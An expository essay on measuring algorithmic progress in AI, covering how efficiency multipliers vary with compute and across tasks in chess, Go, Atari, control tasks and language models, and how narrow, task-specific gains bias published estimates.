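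Pruning rules may become more valuable with more computation. As an invented example, suppose a program examines 6 times as many positions for each extra half-move, and a pruning rule reduces this to 5. The rule then cuts the search by a factor of $(6/5)^{10}$, or about 6, at a depth of 10 half-moves, and by about 38 at 20. By contrast, an evaluation term that warns of danger one move early cuts the search by roughly the same factor at any depth, and saves nothing once a neural network has learned to detect that danger.

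This may explain why the two kinds of chess knowledge, evaluation terms and pruning rules, have had different histories. Learning can replace an evaluation term fairly directly, but a network that only judges positions better doesn't replace a pruning rule, which changes how fast the search grows. However, the saving here is in computation during play, while Sutton's argument also covers training.

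### The multiplier as a function of computation

A single number cannot describe such cases. Let $M(C)$ be the number of times more computation an older method needs to match a newer one trained with $C$ operations. Language-model researchers often find that the avoidable part of a model's error falls as $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the method. Setting the errors of the two methods equal gives

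$$M(C) = \left(\frac{A_{old}}{A_{new}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{old}} C^{\,\alpha_{new}/\alpha_{old} - 1}$$

If the two methods have the same $\alpha$, the exponent of $C$ is zero and the multiplier is constant. If the newer method has a larger $\alpha$, the multiplier grows without limit. If it has a smaller one, the multiplier shrinks and eventually falls below one, at which point the newer method performs worse than the older one. A multiplier can also shrink toward one if the older method eventually learns whatever the trick supplied. The formula doesn't cover that case, because the two error curves merge instead of crossing.

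The next table uses invented numbers for three improvements to one game program, and assumes that they don't interact.

| Training computation | Better learning rule (constant) | Hand-written game inputs (shrinking) | New kind of network (growing) | All three | Inputs' share of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5x | 4x | 1.2x | 7.2x | 70% |
| 100 | 1.5x | 2x | 6x | 18x | 24% |
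| 10,000 | 1.5x | 1.1x | 30x | 49.5x | 2% |

The same hand-written inputs account for most of the progress at the smallest scale and almost none at the largest. The 42% Go-specific share in KataGo's ablations also applies to only one scale. KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero shrank at higher levels of play, but that advantage combines general and Go-specific gains, so the comparison does not show which kind shrank. Wu suspected that three of the general methods were still gaining value when the runs stopped. If they were and the Go features were not, the game-specific share would fall in longer runs.

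Language models offer a better-measured case of a shrinking multiplier. Developers usually filter web text before training on it, using rules people designed to keep high-quality pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a random sample of about 670 million tokens (word fragments) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text.

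The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low computation and the best at high computation. This reversal required both a model with at least 330 million parameters and many passes through the data. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. Part of the reason for the reversal is that a model trained on a small filtered set has to reread the same pages, while one trained on the unfiltered text still has new material to learn from. Once the result on the unfiltered text is better than the best possible result on the filtered set, no amount of computation lets the filter catch up. Its multiplier is then zero, which is a measurable form of Sutton's stronger claim.

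The crossing may be a long way off. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to about 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to an archive of 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that using the whole archive may become the best choice as soon as $10^{30}$ operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives $10^{26}$ as the size of current training runs, so on these figures filters would keep some value until training runs had grown about 10,000-fold.

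### Chess engines on old and new computers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to measure $M$ at two scales in chess. His 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually mix the first and third, because programmers write new engines for the computers of their time.

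He offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches, between an engine from the 1990s such as Fritz and a modern one such as Stockfish:

1. Run the old engine on its original hardware, and find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much computation the old engine needs to beat it.

In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware to match the old engine, a multiplier of 100, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern hardware to match the new one. The factor of 100 between these multipliers would measure adaptation. If modern software were better by a constant factor, the two multipliers would be equal.

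He preferred to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics that took more computation to make than developers could have used in the 1990s. Such knowledge is partly stored computation, so counting it as software overstates what programmers achieved. A commenter who had already run similar tests thought books and tables have little effect on the results.

The same commenter guessed that software accounts for about 70% of the Elo gained over 25 years and hardware for 30%, give or take ten percentage points. To support this, the commenter attributed 700 points of Stockfish's gain over eight years to software and 375 to bigger computers, which provided a 400-fold increase in computation. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, or about 600 points at the commenter's own rate of 70 points per doubling, which would make the split closer to 54:46. Another commenter thought 70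 points per doubling was somewhat high, and noted that testing versions of Stockfish against each other exaggerates the gains.

According to the comments, each doubling of computation adds less Elo as computation grows, from about 300 points at very low levels to 70 in normal use and 30 after about ten doublings. A 700-point lead is therefore equivalent to about 5 times the computation at the first rate, 1,000 times at the second and 10 million times at the third. So a chess trick that adds the same number of Elo points at every scale is equivalent to a rapidly growing multiple of computation, and one whose Elo gain shrinks may still be equivalent to a constant multiple.

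Some commenters doubted that the experiment would reveal much about AI. One said that strong modern engines depend on neural networks that would have been impractical to train on old computers. The commenter said KataGo reaches 5 dan on an online server with one processor core and one playout per move, a level that older programs cannot reach even on large clusters. If that is right, the second match has no finite answer for Go. Another objected that chess improved slowly, through many chess-specific tricks, while in some other fields a single paper has reduced the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that if doubling research effort had similar effects in several fields, this would still be evidence about neural networks.

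### Constant and growing gains in language models

Gundlach and colleagues ran a kind of experiment on language models that is missing for game programs. They removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss (how badly a model predicts text). Most gains were small. A newer activation function, the rule that sets how strongly each unit responds, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

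They then trained a modern transformer, a version of it with four innovations reversed, and an LSTM at a range of sizes. The two transformers had almost the same $\alpha$, at 0.093 and 0.089, so the innovations' combined gain changes little with scale. The LSTM's was 0.067. With the values for the modern transformer and the LSTM, the formula above gives a multiplier that grows as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in computation. It is about 6x at $10^{15}$ operations and several thousand at 2023 levels of computation.

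| Change, at the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations | Multiplier | Share of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

At the 2025 frontier, which they put at $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, the scale-invariant innovations contribute less than 10x, and less than 10% of the total. (The paper's abstract gives a larger total, 6,930x, for the period up to 2023.) At $10^{16}$ operations, all algorithmic progress over the decade may amount to only 20x, less than the 32x they attribute to better hardware.

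The savings from the better division of computation vary less regularly with the amount of computation. According to the paper's formula, they are a factor of about 2.6 at $10^{16}$ operations, almost nothing at $10^{18}$, and 3.4 at $10^{22}$, so a test only near $10^{18}$ operations would have missed the benefit.

The large totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates their trend over several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ by up to 25%, with the results at $10^{16}$ operations held fixed, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better, but few researchers have tested this. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress throughout that range.

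Some innovations may also be in the wrong category. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites two papers estimating gains of 7x and 20x that grow with computation.

These results make it risky to multiply published gains together. Even at a single small scale, the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer multiply to 21.7x, but the measured joint gain is 7.9x. (Another passage of the paper has 16.7x and 6.3x, a similar overestimate.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting an engine from a 1908 Ford into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Ford.

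Combining gains measured at different scales adds a separate error. In the invented table, multiplying each improvement's best result (1.5, 4 and 30) gives 180x. The real total is never more than 49.5x, because the game inputs give 4x only in a small run and the network gives 30x only in a large one. An estimate that combines a trick tested on a few chips with a method tested at the frontier would have the same error and greatly overstate the trick's contribution to progress at the frontier.

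The choice of baseline can also create apparent growth. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that use more computation each year but no new ideas. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant when measured against ordinary transformers under the constant 2x assumption. A game program could show the same kind of progress if it were compared with an old rival on ever larger computers, even if its developers added no new ideas.

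## Does a general method bring the same gain in every task?

Even at a fixed scale, a method may save different amounts of computation on different tasks. A learning algorithm with no built-in game rules can still suit some games better than others, and its developers have usually adjusted its settings until it worked well on their own tasks. Someone who applies it to other tasks may get a smaller gain, or none.

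### Heuristics for Atari games

DQN and many later programs look general because they learn dozens of Atari video games with one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters, but they share a few heuristics that researchers developed for Atari. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) replaced four of these heuristics with components that adapt to the task.

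**Rewards.** Points differ enormously between games, and bigger rewards cause bigger changes to the network, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail in another. The usual fix is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. A target worth 10 points and one worth 1,000 then both count as 1, and the program learns to score often instead of scoring highly. The adaptive replacement, PopArt, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns (sums of future rewards) and trains the network to predict the return on a normalised scale. Whenever the statistics change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, it adjusts the weight $w$ and bias $b$ of the last layer so that the real predictions stay the same:

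$$w' = \frac{w\sigma}{\sigma'}, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 50, $\sigma$ is 10, $w$ is 2 and $b$ is 0. For an input of 1, the normalised output is 2 and the predicted return is 50 + 10 × 2 = 70. If the mean rises to 60 and the standard deviation to 20, $w'$ is 1 and $b'$ is −0.5. The output is now 0.5, and the prediction is still 60 + 20 × 0.5 = 70.

**Discounting.** Most programs count a reward $k$ steps ahead as only $\gamma^k$ of its value, which gives them a time horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. The final score has no discount, so discounting deliberately distorts the goal to make learning easier. The adaptive agent starts from some value of $\gamma$, updates its network, checks on new play how a different $\gamma$ would have changed the result, and adjusts $\gamma$ accordingly. The horizons it learned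 reached nearly 1,000 steps in Robotank and fell during training in Double Dunk.

Programs that play Atari games usually repeat each chosen action for four frames, which saves computation and stops the program from jittering between actions. The adaptive agent chooses how long to hold each action, up to six frames.

**Screen images.** The standard procedure shrinks the 210×160 colour screen to an 84×84 grey image and feeds the network four frames at a time, partly because some objects flicker. The adaptive agent takes the raw colour screen as input and uses an LSTM to remember earlier frames.

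Hessel and colleagues trained the fully adaptive agent on 57 games, with eight runs per game, and compared it with versions that each replaced one adaptive part with the old heuristic.

| Part | Atari heuristic | Adaptive part | Better across the 57 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards | clip to between −1 and 1 | PopArt | heuristic, by a clear margin |
| Discount | one tuned value | learned during training | adaptive, slightly |
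| Action repeats | always four frames | learned, up to six | heuristic, by very little |
| Screen images | small, grey, four frames | raw colour and an LSTM | adaptive |

The heuristics were useful, since the agent performed very poorly when trained on raw rewards or undiscounted returns. But none of them was best in every task, even within Atari. PopArt did much better than clipping on Centipede, and the agent without discounting beat some of the strongest programs of the time at Bowling.

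The second experiment used 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which a program moves simulated physical bodies. Hessel and colleagues retuned nothing. They only removed the convolutions, since the inputs were no longer images, and changed the output from a list of actions to continuous values. The adaptive agent did much better on average than the one with the Atari heuristics. On average, it also beat A3C, a related agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although A3C won on a few.

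This experiment swapped all the heuristics at once, so it doesn't show which of them hurt performance. Clipping can't have distorted the rewards, because in these tasks they already lie between 0 and 1. The fixed discount, the fixed repeats and the lack of return scaling are more likely causes. The heuristics also depend on each other. A horizon of 100 steps covers 400 frames with four-frame repeats but only 100 without them. Changing one setting can therefore change how many frames the horizon covers, which changes the size of the returns and so the best learning rate.

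Both experiments compare scores after a fixed amount of play, so neither provides an efficiency multiplier. But they show that the ranking of two methods can reverse between tasks. An estimate based only on Atari would credit clipping with a gain over PopArt that a developer working on the control tasks would not get.

### Different rates of progress on different tasks

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) applied Hernandez and Brown's method to three families of tasks, but counted samples (steps of play) instead of operations. If an algorithm needs $S$ samples to reach a chosen score, its sample efficiency is $1/S$. Sample efficiency matters most where samples are expensive to collect, as with a real robot. Dorner took the numbers from published training curves, mostly from 2015 to 2020, so the results measure progress in that period, not current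 rates.

| Tasks | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Atari, median over 57 games | 10 to 18 months |
| Control tasks, with the simulator's own data as input | 5 to 24 months |
| Control tasks, with images as input | 4 to 9 months |

These ranges are wide. Over two years, a doubling time of 4 months gives a factor of 64, and one of 24 months gives a factor of 2. On Atari, the doubling time depended on which score Dorner held constant. It was 11 months for DQN's score and 18 months for the score of C51, a stronger program from 2017.

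The fastest rates, those for image-based control, are also the least reliable, because the benchmark dates only from 2018 and many of its researchers were aiming explicitly at sample efficiency. Dorner points out that if the trend on one walking task continued, the program would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

Some of the variation comes from methods that suited one family of tasks better than another. Model-based learning, in which a program learns to predict what its environment will do and practises on the predictions, contributed a lot to control tasks. Apart from MuZero, it had not yet matched DQN's performance over all 57 Atari games, though it had helped programs that train on very little data. MuZero was much stronger than DQN, but Dorner could not get its training curves. Other gains in image-based control came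 from extra training targets that helped the network extract useful information from the pictures. These targets are of little use when the simulator supplies that information directly.

### Tuning as a narrow gain

Dorner gives an example of a gain that required no new method. Rainbow, a 2017 program, combines several improvements to DQN. Later researchers changed its hyperparameters to suit training on little data, which improved its sample efficiency on 27 Atari games more than tenfold. Most of this gain came from updating the network more often for each frame of play.

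A method that needs fewer samples can still use more computation. Dorner cites a figure of 32 times more computation per sample for one of the retuned versions. If that figure and a tenfold saving in samples apply to the same comparison, the retuned program used about three times as much computation in total (32 / 10) as the original. Its multiplier would be 10 in samples but about 0.3 in operations.

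A hyperparameter such as the learning rate contains no rules of any game, so it passes the first of the two tests for a narrow gain. But Dorner notes that good settings, unlike insights, often don't transfer to new situations, so tuned values tend to fail the second. The direction in which a setting was changed does seem to transfer. Dorner thinks that other programs that store and reuse their experience could plausibly gain as much from more frequent updates.

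Tuning also distorts trends. If researchers tuned the early programs for final scores and the later ones for sample efficiency, the estimate counts a change of goal as algorithmic progress. Dorner could not retune the old programs and lists this as a limitation, but notes that the fitted trends don't seem to be far off for the early results.

Much of the tuning behind a published result is hidden from readers. Hessel and colleagues point out that a developer who copies settings from earlier work on the same benchmark may not know how much computation went into finding them, or how specific they are to that benchmark.

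### KataGo's methods in chess and Connect Four

Each of the four general methods in KataGo cut the training compute needed on 19×19 Go by a factor of 1.25 to 1.60. Wu called them general because of their design, but didn't test them on another game. Two later projects used some of them elsewhere.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style chess program that trained from random play for 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the hardware for the final run cost $43.20. With 100,000 simulations per move, the program rated 3,251 on a scale based on matches against a search-limited Stockfish 13.

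Braun's final chess program did not use playout cap randomization, which gave a 1.37x gain in KataGo. Braun tried giving a quarter of moves 600 simulations and the rest 150. The 150-simulation moves then took 43% of the search, but the program did not use them to learn which move to play. The method suits the long games of Go, but Braun's chess games averaged only about 104 half-moves, and the network was already learning to predict results well enough.

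Graphics cards made the problem worse because they are efficient when they evaluate many positions at once, and after the short searches had finished, only the quarter of games with full searches remained. In one test, those games filled 86 of the 320 places in each batch.

Light searches caused a separate problem at the end of long games. An earlier version of the program searched late positions only lightly and left them out of its main training data. It then often failed to turn a winning position into a win, and 27–32% of games reached the length limit. The program gave those games a result from a shallow search, and at the worst point these unreliable results affected more than a third of new training positions. The program recovered after Braun restored full searches at the end of games and made several other changes at about the same time.

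Braun kept the other three methods and KataGo's practice of starting with a small network, but has no separate measurement of what any of them contributed. Global pooling appeared to speed up learning without a clear difference in final strength, but the results of that comparison are unavailable. Most of the component tests used one run, a short continuation or a fixed set of old games. The study is therefore good evidence that the methods can work in chess, but it provides none about the size of their multipliers there.

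Trudeau and Bowling have better statistics, but on a much smaller game. They added playout cap randomization and forced playouts to their own Connect Four program, tuned each version separately and trained each one 30 times. Each method made the program learn faster, and combining both with KataGo's way of branching off from earlier positions worked better still.

This is hard to reconcile with Braun's explanation. A game of Connect Four lasts at most 42 moves, so if short games made fast searches pointless, they should have been useless there too. The results may conflict because the two projects measured different things. Trudeau and Bowling measured strength per learning step, and a learning step begins after a fixed number of new training positions. If only fully searched moves count as training positions, as in KataGo, their measure leaves out the computation used by the fast searches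 in between. Braun was concerned with elapsed time, which includes those searches. Or the method may help in chess with better settings or a different batching system.

The gain from Go-Exploit, for example, varies between games. AlphaZero begins every training game from the opening position, so it sees relatively few late positions. Go-Exploit begins most of its games from an archive of positions that came up earlier. The games are shorter, and the program finishes about twice as many for each learning step. The table gives the range of win rates against AlphaZero for four variants.

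| Game | Partway through training | At the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect Four | 48–58% (step 300) | 59–64% (step 600) |
| 9×9 Go | 75–80% (step 300) | 64–67% (step 900) |

Trudeau and Bowling conclude that the saving is much greater in 9×9 Go. They suggest that it may grow with the size of the game, because AlphaZero wastes more of its play reaching new positions deep in a large game, but two games are too few to establish this.

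The gain also appears at different stages of training in the two rows. In Go, Go-Exploit learned much faster, but the two programs ended up at about the same level against a fixed outside opponent. In Connect Four, they were about equal at first, but AlphaZero stopped improving sooner. With different settings, AlphaZero could reach Go-Exploit's final level, but too slowly to be competitive overall. The multiplier therefore depends on the level of play held constant. At a low level, it would be large in Go and close to one in Connect Four, while near the end of training it would be large in Connect Four.

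The best version of the method also differed between games. In Connect Four, the best archive held positions that the search had looked at, while in 9×9 Go, positions from actual games seemed marginally better.

Braun used a related archive for about half of the chess training games, again without isolating its effect. Braun had also considered tuning the chess program on 7×7 or 9×9 Go, where each run would take less computation. But the trial games were very short and strongly favored the first player, and Braun concluded that good settings for them would probably not carry over to chess.

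### One configuration for many tasks

Some recent work tries to remove the need for tuning. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which used a single configuration on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from Atari to simulated robots, and outperformed methods specialised for those domains. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, but it trains on sequences of events that the model generates instead of using the model to search ahead before each move.

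Much of its design deals with the same problem as reward clipping. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

Symlog turns a reward of 10 into 2.4 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9, so the program can still tell that the second is better. Clipping would turn both into 1. Symlog hardly changes small numbers, so the same formula works for games with huge scores and for tasks with rewards below 1.

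DreamerV3 also scales its returns so that one fixed setting for how much to explore works across domains. It divides the returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that gap exceeds 1. It would divide returns that span 500 points by 500 but leave returns that span 0.2 unchanged, because scaling up a tiny difference would mostly amplify noise. Several earlier ways of scaling had no stable settings in the team's tests.

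The claim covers only the configuration, because DreamerV3 trains a separate network for each task. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), lists learning a single world model across domains as future work. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3's performance also varies between tasks. As far as its developers know, DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data, a task that requires a long series of steps, but according to *TransDreamerV3* it succeeds only occasionally.

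Other researchers still change DreamerV3's settings. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) runs it on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, with hyperparameters from a paper on a competing method, and reuses them for two similar benchmarks. The resulting scores don't measure how well DreamerV3's single configuration works, though the change doesn't prove that the original settings would have failed on these tasks.

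DiscoRL goes a step further and learns the learning rule itself, the formula by which a program changes its behaviour after good or bad results. Many agents learn in many environments, and an outer process adjusts the rule so that agents using it do better. In *disco rl*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) explain that they want automated methods to design such algorithms, at a scale that grows with data and computation.

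*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the study, reports that the version called Disco57 beat the best hand-designed rules on Atari. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks not used in its discovery. A second version, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and was stronger.

If variety makes the rule stronger, part of what DiscoRL learns presumably depends on the environments it learns from. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had already suggested in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that automated discovery could produce rules that are more efficient, or rules "better adapted to specific environments". Only more efficient rules would be a general gain, and results on unseen benchmarks are the way to tell the two apart. Little independent evidence existed when DiscoRL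 appeared. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* of a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

### Reporting a gain that varies

A general method's multiplier can differ between tasks. PopArt works without changes on Atari and on control tasks, but it helped on only some of them. None of these experiments measures how much computation one method saves at a fixed level of performance on two different tasks, so they don't show how widely multipliers typically vary.

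The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate what an estimator would need. A team develops a method on task A, and others then try it on tasks B and C.

| Task | Multiplier with the original settings | Multiplier after retuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4x | 4x |
| B | 1.5x | 2.5x |
| C | 0.8x | 1.2x |
| Geometric mean, all tasks | 1.7x | 2.3x |
| Geometric mean, B and C only | 1.1x | 1.7x |

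The published figure would probably be 4x, since most teams measure a method on the tasks they developed it for. Someone applying the method to a new task should expect closer to 1.1x, or 1.7x after retuning. A useful estimate would therefore give the results for each task, separate the development tasks from the new ones, and state whether anyone changed the settings.

The size of a gain also depends on the unit. Rainbow's retuning looks like a large gain measured in samples and possibly a loss measured in operations. Braun tested a rule for ending chess searches early that skipped about 14% of the simulations but shortened the training cycle by only about 3%, because the main bottleneck was elsewhere.

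Counting the tuning can even reverse a result. Suppose that a developer tries $n$ settings on a task, at the price of a full run each, before the final run. If a run takes $C$ operations, the total is $(1 + n)C$, and the multiplier becomes

$$M = \frac{(1 + n_{old})\,C_{old}}{(1 + n_{new})\,C_{new}}$$

Suppose a specialised method needs 20 tuning trials and a final run, each using 1 unit of computation, while a method with fixed settings needs only one run of 2 units. The usual count includes only the final run, so the fixed method's multiplier is 0.5. With the trials included, it is 21 / 2, or 10.5. The lower figure is the relevant one on an old benchmark such as Atari, where good settings are already public and the developer can skip the trials. On a new task the relevant multiplier is 10.5, so measurements on familiar benchmarks will tend to understate the gain from methods that need no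 tuning.

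## How do published estimates treat narrow gains, and does it change the numbers?

None of the main published estimates of algorithmic progress divides its total into narrow and general gains. Each measures progress on some set of tasks, so using it to estimate progress in AI as a whole requires judging how well those tasks represent the rest. Several of the researchers discuss this problem, and a rough calculation can show how much it might matter.

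### Chess, Go and five other fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared software progress with hardware progress in six areas of computing, including games. The aim was to learn how fast AI might improve once AI systems do the research themselves.

| Field | Progress | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | about 50 Elo a year for four decades | about half from hardware |
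| Go | about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades | about half from hardware |
| SAT solving (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in competitions | much faster in retrospective surveys |
| Factoring | record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | hardware's share unclear |
| Physics simulation | varies | about half from hardware, in examples people picked for their progress |
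| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | speed roughly doubled each year | drew attention because of its progress |
| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | some vision tasks sped up |

Grace found that, overall, gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. For the two games, Grace estimated how many rating points a doubling of hardware adds and credited the rest of the improvement to software. This method does not distinguish between gains from a better search method and gains from a larger opening book or a new bonus for a safe king.

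The chess figure suggests fairly slow progress when converted into efficiency. Software contributed half of the 50 Elo gained each year, or 25 Elo. A commenter on Christiano's chess post gave a rate of 70 Elo per doubling of computation in normal use. At that rate, software doubles efficiency every 2.8 years. Hernandez and Brown's image networks doubled in efficiency about twice as fast. The chess conversion is crude because a doubling of computation adds less Elo as programs get stronger.

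Grace warns that people may talk most about the fields that improve fastest, so the estimates are probably optimistic for algorithms in general. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than the ones people care about. For instance, it is easier to measure voice recognition in one fixed setting than to measure how many settings it works in. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems chosen early more than problems chosen after they had improved. For SAT, for example, the surveys found much faster progress than the competitions did.

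Even in the SAT competitions, developers may have tuned their solvers to problems they had already seen, because the organisers publish their problems and reuse some of them.

These warnings are about which fields to study and don't address whether a trick from one field works in another. Grace's broader inference relies on very different fields showing roughly similar ratios of software to hardware progress, which could happen even if every field had to find its own tricks.

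### The 7.5 million figure

Hernandez and Brown make a more direct claim about AI as a whole. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold (the 44x figure runs to 2019). They multiply the two to estimate that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold, but they call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

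The 25x estimate is based only on images, while the largest training runs by 2020 included AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and language systems. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that progress "has a domain specific component" and that 25x may not be representative, but they still think it is probably too low.

The first is that their method leaves out the progress that made AlexNet, the translation system Seq2Seq or the original AlphaGo possible, which they think could be worth 100x or more. They expect this omission to outweigh any bias from domain-specific gains.

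"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports that efficiency rose faster in translation, Go and Dota than in image classification. In Go, it rose 8x in one year. The paper calculates that a further gain of only 3x over the next five years would be enough to beat the rate for image classification, since the total would be 24x in six years, against about 23x at a doubling time of 16 months.

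So measurements from two games help support a higher figure for AI in general, but only weakly, given the doubts about the 8x for Go and the 5x for Dota. The 61x for translation is better evidence, especially since transformers went on to work in many other fields.

Hernandez and Brown also argue that the techniques behind the image gains are "relatively task-agnostic". They list sparsity (leaving out many of the connections in a network), normalisation (rescaling signals between layers), residual connections, better scaling of network size, and automated searches for good network designs. The evidence for this list is mostly indirect. They ran only a few ablations, and when they removed normalisation from one network, they couldn't get it to learn. They add that these techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning.

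### What if 42% were narrow?

Suppose that a share $s$ of the doublings in a multiplier $M$ is narrow. The general part is then

$$M_{general} = M^{1-s}$$

In KataGo's ablations, the Go-specific share was 42.3% before rounding. Removing that share from the 25x image figure on a log scale leaves $25^{0.577}$, or about 6.4x, so effective compute grows by 6.4 × 300,000, or about 1.9 million times. The table also includes two other shares from the discussion of KataGo, 20% if its ownership target counts as general and 68% as the upper limit for its 50x gain over ELF OpenGo.

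| Narrow share of doublings | Efficiency multiplier | Growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25x | 7.5 million |
| 20% | 13x | 3.9 million |
| 42% | 6.4x | 1.9 million |
| 68% | 2.8x | 0.8 million |

The 42% comes from one Go program, so the calculation is only an illustration. The true share for images is probably lower if the techniques are as general as Hernandez and Brown believe. AlexNet already used convolutions, so that image-friendly design adds nothing to the 25x.

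The correction looks large as a ratio but small compared with the growth in physical computation. A 7.5-million-fold increase is 22.8 doublings, 18.2 from computation and 4.6 from algorithms. Removing 42% of the algorithmic doublings takes away about 2, or 9% of the total.

Hernandez and Brown's claim that 25x is too low also holds after the correction if they are roughly right about new capabilities. If the progress they could not measure amounted to 100x, the full multiplier is 2,500x, and treating 42% of its doublings as narrow still leaves 91x. The general part would fall below 25x only if the unmeasured progress amounted to less than about 11x. But they argue for the 100x from examples, and no one has measured it.

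### Images alone

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu) uses more than a hundred image models but only one benchmark, ImageNet. It excludes models designed by automated search because they probably scale differently. That rule would exclude EfficientNet, the network behind the 44x estimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu divide progress into algorithms, computation and data, rather than into narrow and general gains. As with AlphaStar's ablations, the credit each part gets depends on the order in which the parts are added, so they use Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all six possible orders. Algorithms account for 25–71% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compare.

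This method does not identify narrow gains. Its model has a term for publication year, which absorbs every improvement that arrived with time, whether a new kind of layer or a setting that happens to suit ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu limit their main conclusion to the vision models they studied.

Their appendix shows that the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. The computation needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. The last rate, nearly 18 halvings or a factor of about 250,000 a year, is so high because early models could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computation. By comparison, removing 42% of the doublings would lengthen their headline doubling time from 9 months to about 16.

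### Pooling 38 benchmarks

One way to reduce the influence of a single task is to combine many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI (an institute that studies trends in AI) and Google DeepMind, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

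Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

To turn this into algorithmic progress, the team fits a line for models of different sizes made in the same way:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

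$F_m$ is the training computation and $b_m$ measures the quality of the method. Three families of Meta's Llama models give an average $k$ of 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rises by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. That factor ranges from 1 to 50, depending on which Llama family is used to set $k$.

The team knows that one number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests images as well as text. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The team takes this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

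Of all the estimates, these prediction errors come closest to isolating narrow gains, but part of a narrow gain still raises the capability number. Suppose a model has scores on seven benchmarks, about the average number in the data, and each benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The model scores 50% on all of them, so its capability is 0. If its developer then tunes it for one benchmark and raises that score to 90%, the average score becomes 55.7% and the best-fitting capability rises to 0.23.

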